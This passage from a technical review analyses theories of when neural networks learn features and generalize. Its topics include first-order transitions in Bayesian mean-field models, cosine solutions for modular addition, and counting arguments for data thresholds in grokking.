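n_c = σ²·√(u_c·d·N/σ_a²).

With N = 700, d = 150, σ_a² = 8/700 and σ² = 0.18, the square root is about 16,660 and n_c ≈ 3,000, the number of examples that Rubin and colleagues used. The formula is therefore consistent with the reported settings, but this is not an independent test, because the theory had predicted the transition at σ² = 0.18 for that number of examples.

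The calculation holds b and c fixed, so it can misestimate how n_c changes with the settings. For example, with b and c fixed, doubling the width at the same σ_a² raises n_c by a factor of √2, or 41%. But with more data the student also learns more of the linear part, which lowers b and raises u_c. Solving for b again at the doubled width gives an increase in n_c of about 54%.

The larger difficulty is the factor σ². If the noise goes to zero, so does n_c, which cannot be right, because a handful of examples cannot determine a direction in 150 dimensions. The theory determines only the ratio n/σ². The reason lies in the continuum approximation. A component of the target with kernel eigenvalue λ is learned up to the fraction λ/(λ + σ²/n), so doubling the data has exactly the same effect as halving the noise, provided the prior stays the same. (In training, this means reducing the weight penalty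 along with the noise, since the prior variance is the ratio of the two.)

Experimenters can use this equivalence to vary σ² instead of n. Rubin and colleagues kept n at 3,000 and lowered σ² from 0.3 to 0.1, which in the theory is the same as keeping σ² at 0.18 and raising n from 1,800 to 5,400. The equivalence fails when n is small, because the approximation requires many examples, each with a weak influence. With little noise, the network fits each training example closely, and the result depends on which examples it received. This also applies to most grokking experiments, where the network fits its training set perfectly. The theory cannot give a threshold in n for these experiments without an additional argument about what value of σ² to use.

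### What the trained networks did

To test the predictions, Rubin and colleagues trained at least four networks on each of 50 random data sets, or at least 200 networks per setting, for 360,000 passes over the data. They did this at four sizes, ranging from about 90 neurons, 53 input dimensions and 375 examples to 1,400 neurons, 212 dimensions and 6,000 examples. They also changed the prior variance of the output weights with size, so that u stayed the same at any given noise level.

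As the systems grew, a sharp change developed near the predicted σ² = 0.18. Above this value, the networks' average output contained almost none of the cubic part, and below it the cubic part began to approach the teacher's value. The histogram of overlaps also approached the calculated free energy with increasing size, even for rare, large overlaps. Beyond the transition, a randomly chosen neuron had a noticeable chance of being near the outer minimum.

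The evidence for the exact position is weaker. The noise levels were 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so the runs only place the transition between 0.15 and 0.2. At σ² = 0.18, this range corresponds to 2,700 to 3,600 examples. These systems are also small for a first-order transition. The formula for F gives a barrier of about 0.01 between the minima at u_c. Multiplying by d = 150 gives 1.5, so overlaps at the top of the barrier are only about e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times rarer than those at either minimum. Even in the largest networks the factor is only about 8. The two groups of neurons are therefore poorly separated near the threshold, and the measured curves are rounded, as Rubin and colleagues note.

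A fixed kernel would need far more data than these networks to learn the cubic part. A kernel from random weights has no preferred direction, so it treats all cubic functions of the input alike. In d dimensions there are about d³/6 of these, and kernel regression needs a comparable number of examples to pick out the right one. For d = 150, Rubin and colleagues estimate this number at about 500,000, while their networks learned some of the cubic part with 3,000. The kernel estimate comes from counting functions, not from a training run, but it is more than 100 times larger. They call the mechanism assisted learning. The linear part is easy to learn, and learning it aligns neurons with the direction w*, which helps them learn the cubic part.

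### Training error, test error and the delay

The continuum approximation replaces the average over the training set with the average over all inputs, so training and test error are equal and memorization is impossible. At the threshold with ε = −0.3, the average prediction has a mean squared error of 0.3² · 6 + 0.294² ≈ 0.63 on both training and new inputs, about 40% of the target's total variance of 1.54. In a grokking experiment, by contrast, a network below the data threshold fits its training data and fails only on other inputs. The equations therefore describe when features appear, but not the generalization gap that defines grokking.

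Rubin and colleagues therefore trained more networks far from this limit, with only 600 examples, σ² = 0.05 and a stronger cubic part, ε = −1.2. They kept n fixed and reduced the width from 2,800 to 1,400 and then to 700. With σ_a² held constant, a smaller width increases u, because fewer neurons contribute to the fit and the pull on each is stronger. They trained 50 networks at each width for seven million passes over the data.

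At width 2,800, the distribution of overlaps had a single peak at zero. At 1,400, two side peaks had appeared, and at 700 they were larger. The continuum formula is surprisingly accurate here, given how poorly its assumptions hold. With c = −1.2, it predicts a transition at a width of about 2,500, between 2,800 and 1,400. During training at width 700, the test error stayed level or rose slightly for a long time, then dropped sharply. In the narrower networks, the cubic part of the output on new inputs was still growing after progress on the training inputs had slowed.

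In these runs, specialized neurons and delayed generalization appeared together. This is compatible with the conjecture of Rubin and colleagues that first-order transitions are a possible mechanism of grokking, but it does not establish that one causes the other. The runs covered three widths, and width can affect training speed in other ways. An equilibrium theory predicts which state the networks finally reach, but not whether a barrier delayed them on the way. A later section addresses that question.

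### How the threshold grows with the input dimension

In the 2023 paper, Rubin and colleagues also conjectured that n_c grows only in proportion to d, compared with d³ for a fixed kernel. Their equations show this scaling for the ratio of n to a rescaled noise. To extend the result to n itself, they had to assume that the corrections to the continuum approximation stay small when n grows no faster than d. Known corrections for simpler kernels supported this assumption, but they had no proof of it.

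Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, approached the problem with a different argument, which starts from untrained networks. Let p₀ be the probability that a network with random weights drawn from the prior already matches the target. Training on n examples can increase the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(nk/(2σ²)), where k is the mean squared error of a random network. A trained network is therefore unlikely to match the target unless

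n ≥ (2σ²/k)·ln(1/p₀).

Rubin and colleagues estimate the probability p₀ that a network matches a purely cubic target by chance, comparing several ways this could happen. If the inner weights are ordinary random ones, ln(1/p₀) is of order d³. If all N neurons fluctuate more strongly along w*, it is of order (N·d)^(3/4). The third possibility is that M neurons happen to have a large overlap with w*. Each such overlap has a probability of about e^(−d), so together they add d·M to ln(1/p₀). The output weights must also be unusually large if only a few neurons carry the signal, which adds N/M. The sum d·M + N/M is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is 2√(d·N). If N grows in proportion to d, this third way is the most likely, and the required n is proportional to d.

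Experiments with two-layer networks agreed with both predictions. The smallest training set that produced alignment with the target grew in proportion to d, and the number of specialized neurons grew as √(N/d). The threshold for alignment was only 0.1, where 1 is a full match, so these runs measure where learning begins, not how much data a good fit requires. They also show that the linear part of the earlier teacher is not essential, since this target had none.

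The two theories partly support each other. For fixed σ_a², the formula for n_c above is also proportional to √(d·N), although it comes from the free energy of a trained network and not from the odds that a random network succeeds by chance. They also share a weakness. The bound is proportional to σ², so it becomes uninformative when the noise vanishes. Rubin and colleagues suspect that one should then use an effective noise of order 1 to represent the parts of the target that the network cannot yet learn, but they do not prove this. They add that the bound can also be uninformative under mean-field scaling, which the 2023 theory relies on.

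The newer work also shows that the mixed phase depends heavily on details of the network, so a theory with droplets describes some networks well but not others. With output weights of ordinary size, neurons stop specializing once N is much larger than d⁵, and the network returns to the kernel regime. The number of specialized neurons depends on the activation function. Because erf levels off, each neuron's contribution is limited, and many neurons specialize to learn the task. ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input for positive ones, is unbounded, and ReLU networks trained on a parity task instead developed a few neurons with very large weights.

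Much of the group's other work concerns how training changes the kernel. In a competing family of theories, training multiplies the kernel by a single factor. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a network generalizes about as well as one with a fixed kernel. For the cubic teacher this would mean a threshold near d³, since a rescaled kernel still has no preferred direction. *A Unified Approach to Feature Learning in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rubin, Ringel and colleagues) derives both the rescaled and the adaptive kernel from a single calculation and identifies cases that only the adaptive kernel describes. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, by another group (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan), reports that adaptive kernels also achieve lower test error than fixed ones on standard benchmark data.

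Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that, in a broad sense, very wide networks can't learn anything that networks of realistic width can't. Their theorem covers networks of fixed depth under mean-field scaling, with inputs of ±1 and bounded activation functions such as erf, and assumes that training reaches equilibrium. An infinitely wide network can learn a family of targets from a number of examples that is polynomial in d exactly when a network of polynomial width can, and these are exactly the targets that some network of polynomial size can compute. The theorem doesn't settle the conjecture about the cubic teacher, because d and d³ are both polynomials and it doesn't distinguish between them.

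## The mean-field solution for modular addition

Rubin and colleagues applied the same method to modular addition. They chose a network whose solution was already known, so they knew in advance what a specialized neuron should look like. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives this solution. Its weights are cosines, and ordinary training finds weights close to them.

### Gromov's cosine solution

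The network has to add two numbers, i and j. Each hidden neuron has one weight for every possible value of i and one for every possible value of j. It adds the two weights that match the input, squares the sum and sends the result to p outputs, one for each possible answer q. The network's answer is the q with the highest output.

In Gromov's solution each neuron has a single frequency k, which is a whole number, and three phases:

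- the weight for i is cos(2πki/p + θ₁),
- the weight for j is cos(2πkj/p + θ₂),
- the weight to output q is cos(2πkq/p + θ₃).

Squaring the sum of the first two cosines gives, among other terms, twice their product. By a standard identity, this is a wave in i + j plus a wave in i − j. Multiplying the wave in i + j by the output weight gives two more waves, one of which is

½·cos(2πk(i + j − q)/p + θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₃).

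If θ₃ = θ₁ + θ₂, the phases cancel. The cosine for the right answer is then 1 at every frequency, so N neurons contribute N/2. For a wrong answer, the cosines sum to zero if the neurons cover all frequencies evenly. The remaining waves still contain random phases, so their sum grows only like √N. In a wide enough network, the right answer therefore has the largest output.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built such networks for p = 97 with random phases and measured accuracies of 20% with 16 neurons, 62% with 32, 96% with 64, and 99.97% with 128. The same weights still work if ReLU replaces the square, but accuracy with 128 neurons is only 75%, and it takes about 512 neurons to get nearly every answer right.

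Gromov trained the quadratic network with plain gradient descent on 49% of the pairs, without a weight penalty. It grokked, and the learned weights were periodic, with phases that approximately satisfied θ₃ = θ₁ + θ₂. The shape of the wave depends on the activation function. Swaroop trained ReLU networks on 30% of the pairs and found input weights that looked more like square waves than cosines, although the phases obeyed the same relation almost perfectly.

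The cosine solution proves that the network can represent addition, but it does not explain the data threshold because it does not show that training will reach this solution instead of memorizing. Gromov found a critical training fraction for both plain gradient descent and AdamW (an optimizer with built-in weight decay), and it fell as p grew. Its exact value was hard to determine because training takes so long near it. At 20% of the pairs, for example, AdamW succeeded and gradient descent failed, but Gromov could not rule out that gradient descent only needed far more time. Gromov thought the critical fraction could probably be computed but did not compute it.

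### How the symmetries leave one unknown

Rubin and colleagues took Gromov's network, added the noise and weight penalty from their general method, and analyzed it theoretically with all p² pairs as training data. The target is 1 − 1/p for the right answer and −1/p for each of the others, so it averages to zero.

Adding one constant to every i, another to every j, and their sum to every answer leaves the complete addition table unchanged. Because of these two symmetries, the eigenfunctions of the hidden layer's kernel are waves, each with one frequency in i and one in j. The target contains only waves whose two frequencies are equal, and all the nonzero frequencies appear with equal strength.

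The second symmetry needs p to be prime. Multiplying i, j and the answer by the same nonzero constant also leaves the table unchanged, and it turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. Since some constant connects any two nonzero frequencies, all the waves in the target must have the same kernel eigenvalue λ. The network therefore learns every part of the target equally well, and its average error is simply the target times a number a. If |a| = 1 the network has learned nothing, and if a = 0 it has learned everything. The standard regression formula gives

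a = −σ²/(λ + σ²),

where σ² is again the noise strength. (The minus sign is a convention, and only a² matters below.) The cubic teacher needed two such numbers, one for the linear and one for the cubic part.

Both arguments hold only when the training set is the complete table. If it is a random half of the pairs, a shift moves many of them outside the set, so neither symmetry is exact for a network trained on that half.

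### The free energy of one frequency

One can write a neuron's input weights as a sum of waves. Let |w_k|² and |v_k|² be the squared amplitudes at frequency k of its weights for i and for j. The action of the neuron is then a sum over frequencies of

p·[½(|w_k|² + |v_k|²) − u·a²·|w_k|²·|v_k|² + (γ/6)(|w_k|⁶ + |v_k|⁶)],

with the effective interaction

u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴).

The first term comes from the ordinary weight penalty. The second is the pull of the remaining error. It contains a product because a neuron can only produce a wave in i + j by multiplying a wave in i by a wave in j. The third term is an extra penalty of strength γ, which Rubin and colleagues added to the model. At every minimum the two squared amplitudes are equal. Calling their common value Φ, the expression becomes p·F(Φ) with

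F(Φ) = Φ − u·a²·Φ² + (γ/3)·Φ³.

The modulus p acts as the system size. For a² = 1, γ = 3 and Φ = x², this is the free energy x² − u·x⁴ + x⁶ from the opening section, so the transition follows the same steps.

The following is a calculation by hand from these equations. Before any neuron specializes, λ is negligible and a² = 1. A minimum away from zero requires

1 − 2uΦ + γΦ² = 0,

which has real solutions only for u ≥ √γ. This is the spinodal. The new minimum is as deep as the one at zero when, in addition,

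1 − uΦ + (γ/3)Φ² = 0.

Subtracting twice the second equation from the first leaves γΦ²/3 = 1. So Φ² = 3/γ, and u = 2/Φ = 2√(γ/3).

Rubin and colleagues' numerical example uses p = 401, N = 1,000, σ_a² = 0.002/N and γ = 0.0001. With these values, u = 0.000643/σ⁴, so lowering the noise raises u. The outer minimum appears at u = 0.01 (σ² ≈ 0.254) and becomes as deep as the minimum at zero when u ≈ 0.01155 (σ² ≈ 0.236), where Φ ≈ 173.

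Below σ² ≈ 0.236 the network enters a mixed phase, in which both minima stay equally deep, as they did for the cubic teacher. This fixes u·a² at 0.01155. Since u is proportional to 1/σ⁴, |a| must then be proportional to σ²:

|a| = σ²/0.236.

Comparing this with |a| = σ²/(λ + σ²) gives λ = 0.236 − σ². Once all neurons have specialized, the formula of Rubin and colleagues gives λ = σ_a²Φ² = 0.000002 × 30,000 = 0.06, so the mixed phase ends at σ² ≈ 0.236 − 0.06 = 0.176.

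| Event | Condition | σ² by hand | σ² reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer minimum appears | u = √γ | 0.254 | – |
| Mixed phase begins | u = 2√(γ/3) | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| Mixed phase ends | u·a² = 2√(γ/3), λ = 0.06 | 0.176 | 0.175 |

The two values for the end agree well, but those for the beginning differ by 4%. This is more than the system's finite size can explain, because with p = 401 and values of Φ this large, the switch between the minima happens within roughly 0.01% of the critical u. The difference may come from Rubin and colleagues' numerical solution of the equation for a, or from how they read off the onset.

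### Two kinks and no jump

Across the mixed phase, |a| falls linearly from 1 to 0.176/0.236 ≈ 0.75, while Rubin and colleagues report a final value of about 0.7. The share of neurons at the outer minimum of a given frequency rises linearly from zero to one. Halfway through, at σ² ≈ 0.206, half of the neurons have switched and |a| is 0.87.

So the average error is continuous, with a kink at each end of the mixed phase. As the noise decreases, the slope of |a| with respect to σ² changes from nearly zero to 4.2 at the first kink, and from 4.2 to about 3.2 at the second. But a single neuron's squared amplitude at a given frequency jumps from about 1/p = 0.0025 to 173 when the neuron switches. As with the cubic teacher, the transition is first-order in the distribution of the weights but continuous in the error.

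The second kink is much less certain than the first, because the formula for λ appears to lack a factor of 4p², or about 643,000 for p = 401. For random, untrained weights of variance 1, Rubin and colleagues' kernel has the eigenvalue 4σ_a² for the waves in the target. Their later formula, σ_a² times the average of |w_k|²·|v_k|², gives σ_a²/p² for the same weights. Calculating the eigenvalue from the pull term in their action gives the same discrepancy.

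With the factor restored, λ for a fully specialized network would be about 38,600 instead of 0.06. The onset hardly changes, since λ is negligible there either way. But the mixed phase would never end at these settings, however low the noise, and the second kink would disappear. At σ² = 0.176, fewer than two neurons in a million would have to specialize in each frequency. In a network of 1,000 neurons, that is less than 0.002 of a neuron per frequency, so a theory that averages over neurons no longer describes the network. The first-order onset and the continuous fall of |a| after it remain after the correction, at least for networks wide enough to contain many specialized neurons.

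### What the added penalty contributes

Without the sixth-power penalty (the γ term), there would be no equilibrium. The pull term grows as the fourth power of the weights and the ordinary penalty only as the second, so F would fall without limit at large Φ. The cubic-teacher model did not have this problem because its activation function, erf, levels off. In a real quadratic network, a neuron with huge weights would overshoot the target and increase the error, which would stop its growth. The mean-field calculation omits this effect because it holds the error fixed when treating a single neuron, so it needs the sixth-power penalty to limit the weights.

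The position of the transition therefore depends on γ. Solving u = 2√(γ/3) for the noise gives

σ_c² = p·√(σ_a²/N)·(3/γ)^(1/4).

Quadrupling γ moves the onset from 0.236 to about 0.167. Dividing γ by 16 moves it to 0.47, and the onset goes to infinite noise as γ goes to zero. Neither the task nor Gromov's network fixes γ, which also sets the size of the learned weights. At Φ = 173 a single cosine has an amplitude of about 26, compared with a typical weight of 1 before the transition.

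Rubin and colleagues say they chose this penalty for simplicity, because it acts on each frequency separately and so keeps the frequencies independent. They report that a more natural penalty, on the sixth powers of the individual weights, gave similar qualitative results in an approximate treatment. This somewhat supports their conclusion about the type of transition, but not about its location. The alternative is still a sixth-power penalty, whereas ordinary weight decay contributes only the quadratic term.

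The choice also affects what the neurons learn. If the frequencies are independent, a neuron that has specialized in one is as likely as any other neuron to specialize in a second. By the published formulas, at the end of the mixed phase every neuron has specialized in all 200 frequencies (k and −k count as one), and its weights are a sum of 200 cosines with unrelated phases. Trained networks look different. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on the complete table for p = 23, and each neuron ended up with a single frequency. A penalty on individual weights would favor single frequencies, because for the same total squared weight, a sum of many unrelated cosines has a sixth-power penalty about six times that of a single cosine. The more natural penalty therefore probably gives a more realistic specialized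 phase, but it couples the frequencies, and the exact solution requires them to be independent.

At these settings, the equations give the favoured state but not the state in which a training run would end. At the onset, the barrier between the two minima is about 25.7 high in F, which becomes about 10,300 when multiplied by p. A state at the top of the barrier is therefore at least e^10,300 times rarer than one at the minimum, compared with about 8 times for the largest cubic-teacher networks of the previous section. Training that starts from small random weights would never cross such a barrier. The minimum at zero also never disappears, because the term linear in Φ always dominates near zero. For large u, the barrier height is about p/(4u), which shrinks to 1 only at σ² ≈ 0.0025, roughly a hundredth of the calculated onset.

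Rubin and colleagues did not test their theory by training networks on this task. Their evidence is that a neuron at the outer minimum has cosine weights with free phases, as in Gromov's solution. His networks had no sixth-power penalty, and plain gradient descent adds no noise, so their agreement with the theory is limited to the learned features and does not test the threshold.

### No pair is held out

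The training set contains all p² pairs, so none are left to test generalization. The quantity a, which Rubin and colleagues describe as a measure of the test error, therefore measures the training error equally well. Before the transition, |a| is almost exactly 1, so the network fits its training data no better than one that always outputs zero. By contrast, in a grokking experiment below the data threshold, the network fits every training pair.

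Accuracy, the usual measure in those experiments, would not show the transition if computed from the average output. That output is (1 − |a|) times the target, so its largest entry is the right answer for every pair, however small the factor. Individual networks can answer wrongly only because their outputs fluctuate around the average.

The model also uses a single number to describe both feature learning and error reduction, but a trained network can learn the features and still fail to generalize. Swaroop gave random wrong labels to 30% of the training examples, and the trained networks got only 0.4% of held-out pairs right, even though the frequencies and phases in their weights were largely correct. Replacing the input weights with clean square waves and the output weights with cosines, while keeping the same frequencies and phases, raised this accuracy to 95.8%. The model cannot describe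 this case because it has no held-out data.

The control parameter is the noise, because the number of examples is fixed once p is. One could try to bring the sample size back with the continuum approximation used for the cubic teacher, in which training on a fraction f of the pairs has the same effect as training on all of them with the noise strength divided by f, that is, with noise σ²/f. The onset would then be at

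f_c = σ²/σ_c²,

or 42% of the pairs for σ² = 0.1 and the settings above. With the other settings fixed, σ_c² is proportional to p, so f_c would fall as 1/p and the critical number of examples, f_c·p², would grow as p. This agrees with the direction of Gromov's observation that the critical fraction falls with p. But the estimate has the same flaw as the one for the cubic teacher, since the threshold vanishes when the noise does. Gromov's networks had a threshold when he trained them without any added noise.

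A related theory does include the number of examples. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) derived a transition that either noise or sample size can drive in two-layer networks generally. Their theory predicts the onset semi-quantitatively but substantially underestimates how much the networks improve afterwards. They attribute this to a feedback missing from the plain mean-field theory, in which the network's selection of useful input features reinforces itself. This is another reason to trust the calculated start of the mixed phase more than the predictions for what follows.

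### Exact results on training with the complete table

Many of the exact results about how networks learn the cosines also use the complete table. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about the margin, the gap between the right answer's output and the next highest one. If a quadratic network with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons maximizes this margin on all p² pairs, then every neuron is a single-frequency cosine that satisfies Gromov's phase relation, and the network uses every frequency.

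He and colleagues proved that when quadratic networks are trained from small initial weights, the frequencies within a neuron at first grow independently. Each frequency grows faster as its amplitude increases and its phases align, so the one with the largest initial amplitude and the best-aligned phases comes to dominate. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, also found nearly independent frequencies in gradient training. The separation into frequencies therefore does not come only from the penalty that Rubin and colleagues chose. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron, trained on the complete table without weight decay, need not settle on one frequency.

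He and colleagues also held out a quarter of the pairs, but studied this case only by experiment. The network first learned the training pairs and the held-out pairs that appeared in the training set in reversed order. It failed completely on the rest. Then weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss dropped sharply. The proofs do not cover this case, so they give no data threshold.

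### Results with held-out pairs

Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, found a network that one can analyse for any training set. It represents i and j as points on the unit circle in the complex plane, x₁ and x₂, so that addition modulo p becomes multiplication. Each hidden neuron raises a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ to the power k. For k = 2, the output of the whole network is always of the form

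c₀·x₁² + c₁·x₁x₂ + c₂·x₂²,

however many neurons it has. Addition is the function x₁x₂, so the network can represent it exactly. Since there are only three coefficients, three suitably chosen training pairs determine them, whatever the value of p.

This network does not grok because it cannot memorize. In 585 runs with p = 97, covering 39 tasks and several values of k, the networks either learned a task almost immediately, on both training and held-out pairs, or failed even on the training pairs. Whether the task had the right algebraic form predicted the outcome in 99.8% of the runs. A network can fit its training data both below and above a data threshold only if it can also represent wrong tables.

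In the theory of *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025), the output layer first fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. The remaining error signal then drives each hidden neuron separately to increase an energy E(w), which measures how much the sum of the neuron's outputs over all training pairs with the same answer varies from answer to answer.

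For a quadratic network on the complete table, E equals the pull term in the action of Rubin and colleagues, up to a constant factor. Tian's derivation describes gradient training and theirs describes an equilibrium, but both give the same force on a neuron. Rubin and colleagues keep the weights finite with a sixth-power penalty, while Tian fixes the length of each neuron's weight vector as an idealization of weight decay. Increasing the weight on one frequency then leaves less for the others in that neuron, and for odd p the only local maxima of E are weights with a single frequency. This matches what trained networks learn better than a solution in which the frequencies are independent.

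Tian then showed that these maxima survive with high probability when the training set is a random sample of order p·log p pairs from the table. In experiments with 2,048 hidden neurons, the critical fraction of the table needed for generalization fell roughly as (log p)/p, as this predicts. The theorem does not determine the constant factor. For p = 127, p·ln p is about 615 pairs, or 4% of the table, but the networks were still close to the boundary between failure and generalization at 20%.

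The result at 20% also depended on the learning rate. Training ended in single-frequency features that generalized when the rate was 0.001 or 0.002, but at 0.005 it ended in features that memorized, which had a much higher energy E. Training increases E, so the generalizing state was metastable, meaning it was a local maximum lower than the memorizing one. Small steps kept the network near the generalizing state only because it started close enough.

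The theorem gives a number of examples at which a generalizing maximum exists, so it describes something like a spinodal. It does not locate the point where that maximum becomes the best one, and a measured threshold may lie at either point or between them, depending on the training procedure. It also does not prove that training fails with fewer examples. Tian proved that only memorizing maxima remain, but only for training sets in which every pair has the same answer.

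In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied every network that answers the training pairs correctly by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights, so they didn't need to know which one training finds. These networks are an idealized endpoint of long training with weight decay, and one training set can have many of them. For ReLU networks with p² hidden neurons, they proved that at any fixed training fraction, even the worst of these networks gets nearly all held-out pairs right once p is large enough. The critical fraction for these networks must therefore go to zero as p grows. The proof doesn't give a threshold for p = 97 because it concerns the limit of large p, and it doesn't show that training reaches one of these networks.

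The structure of addition is essential here. Gu and colleagues also considered random Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, as in an addition table. No method that sees only a fixed fraction of a typical random Latin square can fill in the rest with any fixed accuracy once the table is large enough. In their experiments at p = 97, all 30 runs on addition tables with scrambled symbols memorized and then generalized. The 24 runs on random Latin squares fitted the training entries but ended with less than 0.14% of the held-out entries right.

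The critical number of examples can grow even as the critical fraction shrinks to zero. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that any learner that treats all answers alike needs at least on the order of p examples. This includes gradient descent and Adam, provided that the output weights are initialized randomly and independently. Such learners therefore still have a data threshold when some pairs are held out, and it grows at least as fast as p. Tian's measured boundary, at about p·log p, is only slightly above this limit.

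None of these results settles whether the transition is first-order once pairs are held out. Tian's coexisting maxima would be expected near a first-order transition, but E describes a single neuron early in feature learning, before the neurons affect one another. In the calculation of Rubin and colleagues, interactions between neurons turned a jump in each neuron into a continuous change in the error.

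## How many examples determine the answer

A data threshold can also follow from simple counting. If a network's answers to new pairs depend on a limited number of unknowns, the training set must contain enough examples to determine them, and one can calculate how many are needed without a free energy. Liu and colleagues did this for ordinary (non-modular) addition.

### Numbers as points on a line

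In the toy model, each number i from 0 to p − 1 has an adjustable vector E_i, called its embedding. The model adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum, E_i + E_j, to a decoder, a small network that has to turn it into the answer. The pairs (i, j) and (j, i) count as one, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 different pairs.

Suppose that the decoder answers every training pair correctly and never gives the same output for two different inputs. If the training set contains two pairs with the same answer, (i, j) and (m, n), the decoder must then receive the same input for both:

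E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.

Relations like this let the network generalize. If E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8 and the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14, it also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen that example.

The representation quality index is the share of all valid relations that the embeddings satisfy. It is 1 if the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line, E_k = a + k·b, and almost always 0 if they are random. Liu and colleagues used the relations they found in trained toy networks to predict which held-out pairs each network would get right, and the predicted accuracy agreed well with the measured accuracy.

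### A case with five numbers

For p = 5, the unknowns are the five positions E_0 to E_4. One dimension is enough, because the same relations hold separately for every component of the vectors. Shifting all the points by the same amount or scaling all the distances by the same factor preserves every relation, so the relations can fix at most three of the five unknowns.

Take the training pairs 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. They give two relations:

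E_2 − E_1 = E_1 − E_0,
E_3 − E_2 = E_1 − E_0.

The first three gaps are therefore equal. With a suitable shift and scale, the points are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and x, where x can be anything. Including the pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 gives a third relation, E_4 − E_3 = E_2 − E_1, which forces x = 4.

If the training set also contains 2 + 2, the decoder answers 4 at position 4. The held-out pair 1 + 3 lands at position 4 with either two or three relations. The pair 0 + 4 lands at x, so the network reliably answers it correctly only after the third relation has fixed x.

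To describe how the points move during training, Liu and colleagues replaced the true loss with an effective loss that leaves out the decoder:

ℓ = (average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over the relations in the training set) / Σ|E_k|².

The denominator keeps the points from all collapsing to zero. The numerator is quadratic, so gradient descent on the positions is linear:

dE/dt = −H·E,

where E is the list of positions and H is a fixed matrix. Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of displacement that decays at its own rate, given by the eigenvalue. Two of the rates are always zero, for the shift and the scale. The third smallest, λ₃, is the rate at which the last error disappears. If λ₃ is also zero, some points remain free and the line never forms. Otherwise it forms in a time of order 1/λ₃.

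For the five numbers, with positions scaled to unit variance, a hand calculation gives λ₃ = 0 for the two relations, 0.23 for the three, and 0.57 if the training set contains all fifteen pairs. At a learning rate of 0.001, the slowest error takes about 4,300 steps to shrink by a factor of e with the three relations and 1,750 with all fifteen pairs. More data therefore speeds up generalization even after the line has become the only solution.

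### The threshold for ten numbers

With p = 10 there are 55 pairs, and the relations have to determine eight unknowns. Liu and colleagues computed the probability that a random training set determines all eight, and found that it rises from zero at a training fraction of around 0.4.

A rough count gives the same figure. If n training pairs have D different answers, they supply at most n − D independent relations, because the first pair with each answer has no earlier pair to match. For random training sets, the average of n − D reaches eight between 21 and 22 pairs, or 39% of the total. An n − D of at least eight is necessary but not sufficient, since some relations follow from others.

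In trained toy networks, the number of steps needed to bring the quality index above 0.95 also rose sharply near 0.4. Above the threshold, the number of steps fell with more data roughly as 1/λ₃, though the agreement was only qualitative. Liu and colleagues counted runs that took more than 10,000 steps as failures, which would include very slow runs, but the theory independently predicts a threshold at the same place.

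Fixing the line does not guarantee perfect accuracy, although Liu and colleagues equate the two. The decoder must also have been trained on each answer at least once. In ordinary addition, the sums 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from only one pair, so if that pair is held out, the decoder can't learn its answer. With 22 random training pairs, about a third of the held-out pairs have an answer that doesn't occur in the training set.

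A sufficient training set also doesn't guarantee that the network finds the line. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 45 of the 55 pairs, twice as many as the threshold requires, while varying the learning rates and the weight decay of the decoder. With some settings the networks generalized quickly, and with others they grokked. When the decoder learned fast and the embeddings changed slowly, the networks only memorized.

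Memorization is possible because a real decoder can violate the assumption that different inputs always give different outputs. It can learn to output 14 at two unrelated positions, and then the shared answer of 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 imposes no relation on the embeddings. The theory gives how much data would be enough for a network that avoids this shortcut, but does not explain why training should avoid it.

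### From the line to the circle

The toy model has addition built in, since it sums the embeddings before passing them to the decoder. A transformer has to learn how to combine its two inputs. The sum also makes the toy model treat i + j and j + i identically from the start.

Modular addition requires a further change. If E_i + E_j had to equal E_m + E_n whenever i + j and m + n have the same remainder modulo p, all the embeddings would coincide, in any number of dimensions. The gaps between successive embeddings would all be equal, including the gap from p − 1 back to 0. Because these gaps form a closed loop, they add up to zero, so each would be zero.

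The trained toy networks instead arranged the numbers in a circle. With number k at the angle 2πk/p, the sum of two embeddings is

E_i + E_j = 2·cos(π(i − j)/p) · (cos(π(i + j)/p), sin(π(i + j)/p)).

Pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, but at different distances from it, and the decoder must give the same output at all of those distances. Liu and colleagues list this among the limits of their theory and suggest measuring distances as the decoder does, so that all points in the same "pizza slice" count as close together. They did not derive a threshold for this case. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, they found no visible structure in the embeddings when the network had only fitted the training data, but a circle appeared at about the time it generalized.

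One can still repeat the rough count with angles. If two training pairs have the same answer, the sums of their angles must be equal up to a whole number of turns. These relations have to fix p − 1 angles, because only a common rotation remains free. For large p, a random training set provides that many relations once it contains about 1.84·p different pairs. For p = 97 this is about 180 of the 4,753 pairs, or 4%. Such a small set would typically miss two or three of the 97 numbers, so determining all the angles requires somewhat more pairs.

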